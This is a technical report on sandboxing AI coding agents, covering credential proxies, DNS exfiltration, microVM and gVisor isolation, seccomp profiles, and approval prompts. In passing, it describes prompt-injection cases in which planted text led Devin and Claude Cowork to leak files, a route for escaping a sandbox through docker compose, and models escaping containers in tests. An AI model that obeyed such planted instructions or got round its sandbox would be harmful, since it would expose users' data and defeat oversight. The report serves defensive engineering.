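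Even a proxy that reads every request can fail if it interprets one differently from the software that handles it next. One of the flaws listed by stack.watch arose because Docker's proxy treated host names as case-sensitive when deciding which replies to censor, although they are not. Code in the sandbox could change the capitalization of the login server's name, still reach the real server, and receive access tokens that the proxy should have hidden. A correct rule also does little to control what a request contains. If a proxy permits only comments on issue 745, a script can still paste an SSH key into one, and anyone can read it if the project is public.

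Name lookups can bypass the proxy. Before a program connects to a site, it normally asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's address, and the query goes to a server run by whoever owns the domain. Code can therefore send data to an attacker by putting the data in a name it looks up under the attacker's domain. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found this was possible in the sandbox mode of an Amazon service that runs code for agents. The mode was supposed to block all network access but allowed lookups. Amazon called this intended behaviour and told customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode.

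NVIDIA recommends restricting sandboxes to trusted DNS servers. This stops code from contacting an attacker's DNS server directly, but an ordinary trusted server will still forward queries to it. Docker Sandboxes had this problem until 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the sandbox's DNS server forwarded all queries to the host's DNS server, even for names that weren't on the allowlist. The sandbox's DNS server must also refuse to look up such names.

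### What an allowed service can reach

If a policy lets code use a service, the code can also use whatever that service can reach or do. According to Docker's *17,600 Actions*, the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct internet access but got out through a package service they were allowed to use. An attacker can also misuse a service that has no flaw. For example, a code-hosting site accepts uploads to any account whose password or token the uploader has, so an allowlist that names the site permits uploads to the attacker's account as well as the user's.

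A proxy that supplies the credentials itself can make that distinction if it removes any other credentials from the request. stack.watch lists a flaw in Docker's proxy, published in October 2026, that let code in the sandbox add its own credential in a header the proxy didn't clear. Some services would then have handled the request under the attacker's account, where the attacker could read the data in it.

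### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Programs usually get their keys from environment variables, and a leaked key can be in use before anyone notices. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 container images with decoy keys inside. In the first round of 100 images, strangers tried the keys for Amazon's cloud after a median of 51 seconds and had tried all of them within 15 minutes. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. Bots search public images constantly, so a key stolen from a private sandbox may not be used as fast. Still, the results are a reason to restrict a key's permissions in advance rather than rely on cancelling it after a leak.

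A sandbox is safer if it never holds the real API key. Docker's *Empty sandboxes break developer experience* describes how Docker Sandboxes does this. Inside the sandbox, the variable `MY_SERVICE_API_KEY` contains only the placeholder `proxy-managed`, so a script that prints all its variables doesn't reveal the key. To make a request, a script reads the variable as usual and puts the placeholder in the header. The proxy on the host recognises the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. In the settings Docker documents for Anthropic's Claude, one entry links `api.anthropic.com` to the Anthropic key, and another names the header that carries it.

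According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), the company, which rents out sandboxes, kept a customer's key in the memory of a process inside the sandbox. Its standard setup also let any user become administrator without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the key and act as the customer. Daytona fixed this on the day a researcher reported it.

A script can use a key without being able to read it. Any request the proxy permits goes out with the real key attached, so the script can spend the user's money or delete their data if the key allows it. SSH keys can be misused in the same way. @IT explains that Docker Sandboxes connects the sandbox to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds keys and answers login challenges with them, so that commands such as `git push` work. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but while the sandbox runs, it can use the key to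 log in to any server the network policy allows. This is safer than a stolen key because the access ends with the sandbox.

The arrangement also fails if a key enters the sandbox by another route. Until July 2026, connecting to a sandbox over SSH passed in variables such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the user's machine. Version 0.37.1 stopped this by default, according to earlier release notes from Docker (2026).

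A more serious flaw in the same product exposed keys even though the microVM worked as intended. It affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. Users can extend Docker Sandboxes with kits, packages that set up an agent and state which sites should receive which key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, Docker recorded the sites that could receive the key when a developer approved a kit. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not that the site was still the same. If the kit's author, or someone who had taken over the kit, published an update that named a different site, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection, with no record that the proxy had attached a key.

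Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and, according to PCQuest, demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The trusted proxy on the host sent the key, so no code had to escape from the microVM, and a stricter system-call filter or a separate kernel would not have helped.

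Version 0.55.0 checks the destination each time and treats a key with no approved destination as missing, IT之家 reports. Docker had already applied a similar rule to keys that users set up themselves. Since version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, the proxy attaches such a key only if the user has listed the hosts that may receive it, according to Docker's release notes.

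## Giving the code a separate kernel

Seccomp, Landlock, namespaces and ordinary containers all depend on the host's kernel. Docker and similar tools start a program in its own namespaces, give it a seccomp filter and limit its memory and processor time, but the program still makes its system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. All of these sandboxes are secure only if the kernel code that the sandboxed program can reach has no exploitable bug.

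*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) discusses Dirty Pipe, a 2022 kernel bug that let an unprivileged user write to memory pages that should have been read-only. The bug was in the kernel's code for pipes. Shells use pipes to connect one command to the next, so a system-call filter that permits normal shell commands can't stop a script from reaching that code.

Filters do reduce the risk. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which suggests that blocking rarely used calls removes much of the danger. It also cites a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224 different system calls to run without problems. Because blocking more calls breaks more programs, Agache and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built a system to avoid having to choose between security and compatibility.

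Some container escapes don't start with a kernel bug. One of the seven that Moore and Zenla examine used a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) found that frontier models could escape containers with known misconfigurations, though Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that none solved the kernel-level tests.

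### One file read in four arrangements

Suppose a script opens `data.csv` and reads it. In a container, its `openat` call goes straight to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter allows the call, the kernel finds the file among the container's directories, and a `read` call copies the contents into the script's memory. To escape the container, an attacker needs one exploitable bug in the kernel code that handles the permitted calls.

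gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to divert the script's calls to the Sentry. The Sentry handles some of them alone. If the script asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel receives no call. But `data.csv` is on the host, so the Sentry asks a helper process called the Gofer for the file. The Gofer supplies a file descriptor, and the Sentry makes its own `read` call on the host. The script can't choose the arguments of that call.

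The Sentry has its own strict seccomp filter. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can't open host files or create host sockets unless the administrator has enabled direct file access or host networking. A log in *Gvisor inside* (2018) shows a filter that permitted 55 host calls. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the calls the filter permits. The two kernels share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

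A virtual machine gives the script a complete Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware separates this guest kernel from the host. Firecracker, the system that Agache and colleagues describe, runs microVMs for Amazon's Lambda service, which executes short programs for many customers on shared machines. The script's `openat` and `read` calls go to the guest kernel. If the guest kernel already has the file in memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests blocks from a virtual disk, and Firecracker reads them from a disk-image file on the host. The path `data.csv` never reaches the host's kernel. Amazon chose virtual disks over shared directories because filesystem code is large and complex, and a virtual disk keeps much of the host's filesystem code out of the guest's reach.

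To reach the host, an attacker would first have to take over the guest kernel, which Firecracker's design treats as untrusted from the start, and then exploit a bug in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the program usually used in its place. An attacker who exploits Firecracker is still inside a second sandbox on the host, but one who exploits KVM may not be, because KVM is part of the kernel that enforces that sandbox.

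WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a program called a runtime translates and executes. WebAssembly code has its own block of memory and no instruction for making a system call, so it can affect the outside world only through functions that the runtime provides. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions. Before the code starts, the launcher has the runtime open the project directory and give the code a handle to it. To read `data.csv`, the code passes the runtime the handle and the file's name. The runtime checks that the path stays inside the directory, opens the file through the host's kernel and returns a new handle. Code with no handle to the directory that holds the SSH key can't open the key.

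This protects files well but doesn't give the code a separate kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in the runtime gains the permissions of its process and can make system calls directly to the host. The launcher can put a seccomp filter on the runtime to limit these calls.

### Startup time

Published startup times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about 20, mostly because the people who measured them timed different things.

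| Source | What the time covers | Docker | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agache and colleagues (Amazon, 2020) | Boot to application code | – | – | – | Under 125 ms |
| *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (academic, 2021) | End-to-end startup | – | – | Over 600 ms | About 350 ms |
| Moore and Zenla (Edera, 2025) | Complete container start | 572 ms | 684 ms | 1,913 ms | 2,422 ms |

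Amazon tested its own product on a 48-core server with a minimal guest kernel and no network connection. Its engineers report that a network interface added about 20 milliseconds and that Ubuntu's standard kernel would have added 900. Moore and Zenla of Edera, which sells a competing system, used an 8-core Xeon machine. They timed everything up to the start of a container inside the microVM, with the container's files already on the machine. Edera's product took 1,121 milliseconds in one mode and 2,517 in another, slower than Firecracker. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) notes that Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, has to set up both namespaces and a virtual machine. That study's figures are the only ones in the table that don't come from a vendor.

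For a data-analysis script, loading packages can take much longer than starting the kernel. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gVisor sandboxes on a server with two AMD EPYC 7552 processors. Starting a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine and importing three common Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) took 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the part of the image that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds.

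Their remedy is to save a snapshot of a sandbox's memory after the packages have loaded and start new sandboxes from copies of it. Restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte. The team replayed code from agent runs on three data-analysis benchmarks, first in each benchmark's own environment and then in sandboxes started from snapshots. Setup time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and total time from 4.40 hours to 3.35. These are the developers' own results, and they concern data science, where packages are unusually large.

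Amazon keeps spare microVMs running so that users don't have to wait for one to boot. At 125 milliseconds per boot, it needs one spare for every eight new microVMs a second. A coding agent can also reuse one sandbox for a whole session, so it waits for startup only once, but files and processes from one step remain in the next.

### Overhead and compatibility

A separate kernel barely slows pure computation, because the processor still executes the script's instructions directly. In Moore and Zenla's prime-checking test, Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers performed within 1% of one another. Firecracker ran at half their speed. Moore and Zenla attribute this to the software that connected it to the container tools, which used the four virtual processors poorly.

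The difference is larger for system calls. gVisor diverts each one to the Sentry, while a guest kernel handles calls from its own programs directly. Moore and Zenla found that `fork`, which clones a process, was slower under gVisor than under Docker but faster under Kata and Firecracker. A test of the nginx web server took 15 milliseconds under Docker and 220 under gVisor. They also timed a build of the Linux kernel, which is closer to a coding agent's work. It took much longer under both gVisor and Kata than under Docker, so a guest kernel's fast system calls don't guarantee a fast build. The build needed too much memory to run in their Firecracker setup.

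*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's use of gVisor, reports smaller overheads of 20 to 40% on sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new TCP connection. It describes these as acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That argument works for an agent that reads a few files between responses, but it is weaker for one that runs a build with thousands of file operations.

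Firecracker's main drawback in Amazon's tests was slow disk access. The hardware could perform more than 340,000 small reads a second, but a microVM reached only about 13,000 because Firecracker handled them one at a time. Amazon planned to fix this, so the figure may not apply to current versions. Memory overhead was about 3 megabytes per microVM, compared with 131 for QEMU.

The gVisor project argues that virtual machines waste resources because each needs a fixed allocation in advance. Amazon's experience suggests that this waste is manageable. Amazon reports allocating the microVMs on a machine a combined total of up to ten times its memory and processor capacity, since most of them are idle at any moment.

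gVisor can't run programs that need a kernel feature the Sentry lacks. Wang and Zheng warn that this can affect build tools that depend on the details of particular system calls. Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel, and Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in it except programs that needed specific hardware. However, Firecracker needs the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud machines don't expose because they are virtual machines themselves. Moore and Zenla compare Amazon's bare-metal machines, at more than $4 an hour, with its smallest virtual ones, at under one cent. The comparison exaggerates the penalty because the bare-metal machines are far larger, but someone who needs only one small sandbox can't rent a fraction of one. gVisor's default mode works on an ordinary virtual machine.

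WebAssembly is the most restrictive of the four. A Python interpreter compiled for WASI can run the `data.csv` script, but packages with compiled parts, such as pandas, need their own WebAssembly builds. Standard WASI also has no function for starting another process, which rules out most shell commands and build tools. Amazon considered a related approach for Lambda, isolating code with a language runtime such as Java's, but rejected it because customers upload arbitrary Linux programs. Coding agents also need to run arbitrary Linux programs, so WebAssembly suits short calculations better than software development.

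### Which process gets the strict filter

In a microVM, generated code can make any system call without exposing more of the host, because the guest kernel carries out the call. The launcher can therefore use a permissive filter inside the guest, or none, and nobody has to predict which calls an unread script will need. The script can use io_uring, since io_uring requests also go to the guest kernel. If it opens an internet socket that way, the traffic still has to leave through the virtual network card, where the host can apply rules.

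The strict filter belongs on the Firecracker process. Before the guest starts, a wrapper called the jailer puts Firecracker in its own namespaces, gives it an almost empty root directory and removes its privileges. The jailer also installs a filter that allows only 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 operations of `ioctl`, a call that sends commands to devices. Most of those operations control KVM.

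Such a narrow list is practical because Firecracker, unlike Python, does the same few jobs whatever the script does. Its developers can work out which calls it needs and test the list before each release. QEMU can need as many as 270 calls, so a filter for it would have to be much looser. gVisor likewise puts a strict filter on the Sentry, and nobody has to adjust it for each script.

A system-call filter inside the microVM guest is still useful if the agent's own software runs there too, because only the guest's controls then prevent a script from changing the agent's configuration. A script that exploits the guest kernel can bypass those controls, so it is safer to run the agent outside the microVM and send in only the generated code.

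### What the code can still reach

A separate kernel doesn't protect files that the launcher makes available to the code. gVisor's `runsc do`, a command for quick trials, gives the code read-only access to the host's entire filesystem by default. A script started this way can read an SSH key stored on the host, even though it can't easily attack the host's kernel.

Network access needs separate rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex model, describes an early use of gVisor together with network restrictions. The researchers used the model to generate 200 programs for each of 164 programming problems, or 32,800 programs that nobody had read. They ran the programs under gVisor because a malicious container could compromise a host whose resources it shared. Firewall rules blocked every connection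 except those needed to control the experiment. The programs only had to pass tests, so they didn't need the internet, but a coding agent that installs packages needs some access.

An agent with network access can leak data through features that work as intended. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how text planted on a website led the coding agent Devin to start a web server that exposed its files, and then to make the server public with a tool meant for testing. The attack needed no kernel bug, so a separate kernel would not have stopped it.

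A script can read a key inside a microVM as easily as one inside a container. The system in *Tracekit Box* (2026) starts a Firecracker microVM for each job, so it keeps the agent's credentials outside the microVM. Docker Sandboxes also keeps them outside.

Code on separate kernels may also share a processor, and some attacks infer another program's data from traces it leaves in the processor's internal memory. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five sandbox systems, cites a 2023 study in which one such attack leaked data between Firecracker microVMs. Amazon recommends several defences, including turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time. Some of these defences reduce performance, and Agache and colleagues accept that users in less demanding settings may leave them out. The defences matter most to a company that runs code for strangers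 on the same machine, and much less to a developer running one agent on a laptop.

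## How needs differ between tasks, and the fixed profiles in use

Most sandboxes for coding agents apply a fixed profile, a policy written before the task is known and left unchanged while the code runs. Its author has to guess what the code will need. The task fails if the profile is too narrow, while a harmful script gets permissions the task didn't need if it is too wide. A separate kernel removes most of the guesswork about system calls, but someone still has to choose in advance which files and sites the code can access.

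### Missing and excess calls

Let N be the set of system calls that a task needs and P the set that a profile allows. The missing calls, N \ P, are those the task needs but the profile does not allow. The excess calls, P \ N, are those the profile allows but the task does not need. A profile that fits the task exactly has no missing or excess calls.

An invented example shows why one profile rarely fits several tasks. Suppose sorting a file needs a base set of 40 system calls to start the interpreter, read, write and exit. Installing a package needs the base set and 12 more calls. Building and testing a program needs the base set and 15 more, 5 of which the installer also uses. The table shows how four profiles would fit these tasks.

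| Profile | Sorting (needs 40) | Installing (needs 52) | Building and testing (needs 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base only, 40 calls | Exact fit | 12 missing | 15 missing |
| Fitted to installing, 52 calls | 12 excess | Exact fit | 10 missing, 7 excess |
| Fitted to building, 55 calls | 15 excess | 7 missing, 10 excess | Exact fit |
| Union of all three, 62 calls | 22 excess | 10 excess | 7 excess |

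Only the last profile breaks none of the three tasks. If no task may have a missing call, P must contain every task's N, and the smallest such set is their union, which has 40 + 12 + 15 − 5 = 62 calls. Each task's excess is 62 minus the number of calls it needs, so the task that needs the fewest has the most unneeded permissions. A fourth task could enlarge the union but never shrink it. An agent that accepts any request has no final list of tasks, so a profile meant to suit all of them must grow whenever a new task needs a call it lacks.

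These counts give every call equal weight, though some calls matter more than others. A missing call can stop a build, or it can make no difference because a library falls back on another call. Most excess calls are of little use to an attacker, but one that exposes a kernel bug can let the attacker escape the sandbox.

### Why needs vary

The system calls needed for a single task, such as building a program, vary with the language runtime and the C library. On machines with several banks of memory, the Java virtual machine and Go programs may choose which bank to use, with calls such as `mbind` that a short Python script has no reason to make. According to the source code of ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, glibc has started threads with a newer call, `clone3`, since version 2.34. A filter that blocks `clone3` with the error `EPERM` breaks every multithreaded program, because glibc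 falls back on the older `clone` after `ENOSYS` but not after `EPERM`.

The set of system calls a program needs can change with the processor architecture, even when the source code stays the same. On 32-bit x86, Go programs open and use network connections through `socketcall`, an old system call that combines many socket operations under one number. The same programs compiled for 64-bit x86 use separate calls such as `socket` and `connect`.

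New kernels add system calls, and programs start to use them. Moby's *Commit Graph*, the change history of the open-source project behind Docker, shows that developers reviewed Linux 5.14, 5.15 and 5.16 in 2022 and added new calls to the default profile. They added the Landlock calls in May 2022, about a year after Landlock appeared in Linux. Until a Docker release included that change, the default profile stopped programs in containers from using Landlock to restrict themselves.

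Commands also start other programs. An `npm install` may run a compiler if a package has parts written in C, so the command's needs depend on which packages the project lists. Needs also depend on which tools the agent picks. OpenAI's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) lists shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and any other programs the agent decides it needs.

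Failures trigger system calls that a successful run never makes. A test suite that passes may never use `kill`, but if one test hangs, the test runner needs it to stop that test. Such failures are rare in finished software but common in an agent's work, because the agent writes code, runs it and fixes what fails.

### Same calls, different files and sites

Tasks often differ more in what they act on than in which system calls they make. Tidying a project and wiping a home directory both use calls that list and delete files, and allowing the 62 calls in the example would permit both.

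It helps to count permissions instead, each made up of an operation and its object, such as "write to `~/.npm`" or "connect to `registry.npmjs.org`". The definitions of missing and excess permissions stay the same, and a profile that breaks no task must still contain the union of the tasks' needs, but that union can be far more dangerous. Anthropic mentions `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` as tools that may need to write outside the project. The first two manage servers, and the files they need often include credentials for those servers. If one profile covers both a deployment and the sorting script, the script can read the deployment credentials.

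Linux has only several hundred system calls, so the combined set that different tasks need is limited, unlike the files and sites they might need. The profiles in use differ in which of these they try to control.

### Docker's default allowlist

Docker applies a seccomp filter to every container unless the user chooses another. Docker describes this filter as moderately protective and widely compatible, and says it disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. That figure dates back at least to the documentation for version 1.12.2. The current documentation has a table of significant blocked calls with 55 entries, some of which cover only certain arguments.

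The filter is an allowlist, but it allows so many calls that most programs run normally. Some of the blocked calls would affect the whole machine, because containers share one system clock and one kernel key store. Others load kernel code or restart the host, which a container normally lacks permission to do anyway. The rest include calls that attackers have used to escape containers, such as `open_by_handle_at` and the io_uring family, and calls that reveal information about the host.

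The profile blocks some legitimate work, such as building a container image inside a container. The GitHub user F30 publishes a modified profile that allows the additional calls needed for this. A coding agent working in a container would run into the same problem if a user asked it to test a `Dockerfile`, which contains the instructions for building an image. Docker also lets users switch the filter off with the option `seccomp=unconfined`, which allows the build but also allows every other call that the profile blocks.

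Some of the same calls are useful to attackers. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw whose exploit used `unshare` to create namespaces. Docker's filter blocks `unshare`, so it would have stopped the exploit. Tools that build images also create namespaces, so a profile that lets them work can allow the same kind of attack.

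Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026, is the clearest case of a harm that the profile permitted. Docker (2026) explains that the flaw was in `AF_ALG`, a type of socket that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. The kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory, and the flaw let an unprivileged program change those copies. A script could alter the copy of a program that runs with administrator rights and then start that program. Since all containers share these copies, the change also reached the host and any other container that used the same file. Every unpatched kernel since 2017 was vulnerable, and the attacker needed only permission to create an `AF_ALG` socket, which Docker's profile gave to every container.

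Docker's first fix made the filter refuse `AF_ALG` when a program called `socket`. Programs could still request `AF_ALG` through `socketcall`, which stores the kind of socket in memory behind a pointer, where a seccomp filter can't read it. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely in version 29.4.2, assuming that only very old programs still used it. The change cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including Go programs and the game tools SteamCMD and Wine.

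Docker 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and moved the check to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that examine a socket as the kernel creates it, whichever call requested it. A host that runs neither still has the gap. Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as blocked, so the profile itself is the more reliable place to check the rule.

Moby's developers had tried to narrow this rule years before. Moby's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* limited containers to five kinds of socket because the others got less scrutiny and might have security flaws. `AF_ALG` was not among the five. Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* undid the change because a program could bypass it with `socketcall`. The narrower list would not have stopped an attacker who knew about `socketcall`, but it would have blocked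 the direct route to Copy Fail before anyone had found the flaw.

Cormack advised users who want such a rule to block all 32-bit calls first. Docker can't do that by default, because some of its users run 32-bit programs. A launcher whose agent uses only 64-bit tools can do so without losing anything. The first line of the sample filter earlier in this report blocks 32-bit calls.

### ai-jail's denylist

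ai-jail puts a coding agent inside Bubblewrap and Landlock and then adds a seccomp filter. The filter is a denylist. Its source code explains that agents run arbitrary compilers, language runtimes and tools whose needs nobody can predict, so the filter blocks calls known to be dangerous and allows the rest. In version 0.9.0, it blocks 43 calls on 64-bit x86 and 48 in a stricter "lockdown" mode.

Docker and ai-jail start from opposite defaults but have similar lists. They differ on several system calls, and each difference affects some real job.

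| Operation | Who might need it | Docker's default | ai-jail 0.9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ptrace` | Debuggers and strace | Allowed on Linux 4.8 and later | Denied |
| `mbind` | Java and Go programs on large machines | Denied | Allowed except in lockdown |
| `AF_ALG` through `socket` | Programs that use the kernel's encryption | Denied since version 29.4.2 | Allowed |
| `unshare` | Tools that create containers | Denied | Denied |

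ai-jail's code describes the calls it always blocks as having no legitimate use for coding agents. That is too strong in the case of `ptrace`. A user may ask an agent why a C program crashes, and the agent would normally start the program under a debugger, which needs `ptrace` to stop it and inspect its memory. ai-jail's reason for the block is that the same call could let a script read credentials from another process in the sandbox.

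The filter's denylist doesn't include `socket`, so a script running under version 0.9.0 could create the `AF_ALG` socket that Copy Fail requires. Docker had the same problem.

Another weakness is that the list blocks some calls but omits close equivalents. It blocks `adjtimex`, which adjusts the system clock, but not `clock_adjtime`, which can do the same. It blocks `quotactl` but not `quotactl_fd`, which arrived in Linux 5.14. These omissions matter little, because an ordinary process lacks the permission to use the calls for anything harmful. The list also blocks `unshare` but deliberately allows `clone3`, which can create namespaces too. Programs need `clone3` for threads, and the code relies on Bubblewrap to contain any namespaces that a script creates.

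### The Codex sandbox

By default, commands run by OpenAI's Codex can read files almost anywhere, write in the project and in temporary directories, and make no internet connections. Wiesen describes the write limits as a compromise, since unlimited writing would make the agent unsafe and very tight limits would make it constantly ask for approval. Blocking the network keeps malicious code from sending data out.

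According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex enforces this policy differently on each operating system. On macOS, it generates a Seatbelt profile. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock for some hosts where Bubblewrap can't enforce the policy. If the system can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex doesn't run the command.

Windows had nothing suitable. Its AppContainer sandbox is for apps whose access needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can't work directly on the user's files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Wiesen's team also considered marking the project as a low-trust area, but that would have let every low-trust process on the machine write to it.

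On Windows, Codex uses a security identity that belongs to no real user and has permission to write in the project. It starts each command with a restricted token, the object Windows uses to determine what a process may do. Windows then allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list in the token, which includes the new identity, have permission to make it. Setup denies the new identity write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, so those folders stay read-only inside a writable project.

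Network access was harder to restrict. The first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and placed a fake `ssh` command ahead of the real one. This worked for programs that used these settings, but any program could ignore them and open a socket directly. Windows Firewall couldn't block only the sandboxed commands' connections because those commands ran under the same account as the user's other programs. Codex now runs commands under a separate account, `CodexSandboxOffline`, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the first version didn't need.

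The separate account made the sandbox stricter than OpenAI wanted. Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder, so simple file reads failed. To keep ordinary tasks working on Windows, OpenAI had to add the default policy's broad read permission deliberately. Setup now grants the new account read access to the user's folder and to common program folders.

The policy blocks even routine uses of `git commit`, because Git has to write to `.git`. The same restriction stops a faulty script from destroying the project's saved history. But the script can still delete all uncommitted changes, because the sandbox treats that as a normal write.

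Users can define narrower profiles. One example in OpenAI's documentation blocks all reads except those of the project and a minimal set of system files. Another uses a pattern to make `.env` files unreadable inside a writable project. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. In that case, it searches only to a depth that the user sets, so a `.env` file in a deeper folder could remain readable.

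### Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime

Sandbox Runtime is an open-source program that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the program restricts access to both files and the network because a hijacked agent could do serious harm with free access to either.

The runtime uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each site against a list and prompts the user about new ones. In Claude Code, commands can write to the project and a temporary directory, and read other files by default. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access.

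`docker compose`, which starts a group of containers, is a legitimate command that may not work inside this sandbox. Anthropic's documentation shows how to exempt it so that it runs with the user's full permissions. If the agent sends `npm ci && docker compose build` as one command line, the whole line stays in the sandbox unless the user has also exempted `npm ci`. But `docker compose` takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent could change that file inside the sandbox and then use the exempt command to carry out the new instructions outside it.

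The default settings permit data theft through a site the user has approved. For example, a sandboxed script can read `~/.aws/credentials` and upload it to such a site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar theft that an outside party demonstrated in Claude Cowork, a related product that runs in a virtual machine. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account at `api.anthropic.com`, a site the product must reach to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to that site only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

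GitLab also uses Sandbox Runtime, for agents that work on its customers' projects, and has loosened its profile to accommodate ordinary tasks. An earlier copy of GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* has a profile that permits writes in the project and in one subfolder of `/tmp`. *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* then proposed permitting writes in all of `/tmp`, on the grounds that the risk was low and that language models naturally write there. The profile in GitLab's current documentation permits these writes.

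At the same time, GitLab closed a security gap by moving the sandbox's settings file. The earlier profile kept the file in the subfolder of `/tmp` where sandboxed code could write, while the current one keeps it in a folder that sandboxed code can't write to. The current profile still permits connections only to GitLab's own domains and local addresses, so an agent couldn't download a package from npm's public registry unless the registry were added to the list. The profile does allow uploads to `gitlab.com`.

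### Asking the user for wider access

When a profile blocks something a task needs, the agent usually asks the user for approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex normally acts freely within its limits and asks before going beyond them. Wiesen recalls that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there either approved nearly every command, including those that only read files, or gave the agent full access.

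Approvals vary in how much they grant. When Claude Code asks about a new site, the user's approval adds that site, but when a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it without the sandbox. If a build failed because it couldn't write to one cache folder, rerunning it unsandboxed grants that permission along with all the others the user has. Anthropic recommends adding the folder to the profile instead, which takes more effort because the user has to find out which folder it was. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

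Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests concern routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some kinds of request much more closely than others.

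Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on a coding task with Claude Code, and at some point the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer that Anthropic sells as part of Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands.

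The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic published the results to support making its automatic reviewer the default. Even so, the refusal rate is low enough that developers could be several times more careful than these testers and still approve many dangerous commands.

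A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests because commands that stay within its limits don't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, Sandbox Runtime cut these requests by 84%. If repetition wears down attention, having fewer requests should lead people to examine the remaining ones more closely. The experiment suggests that this benefit is limited, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

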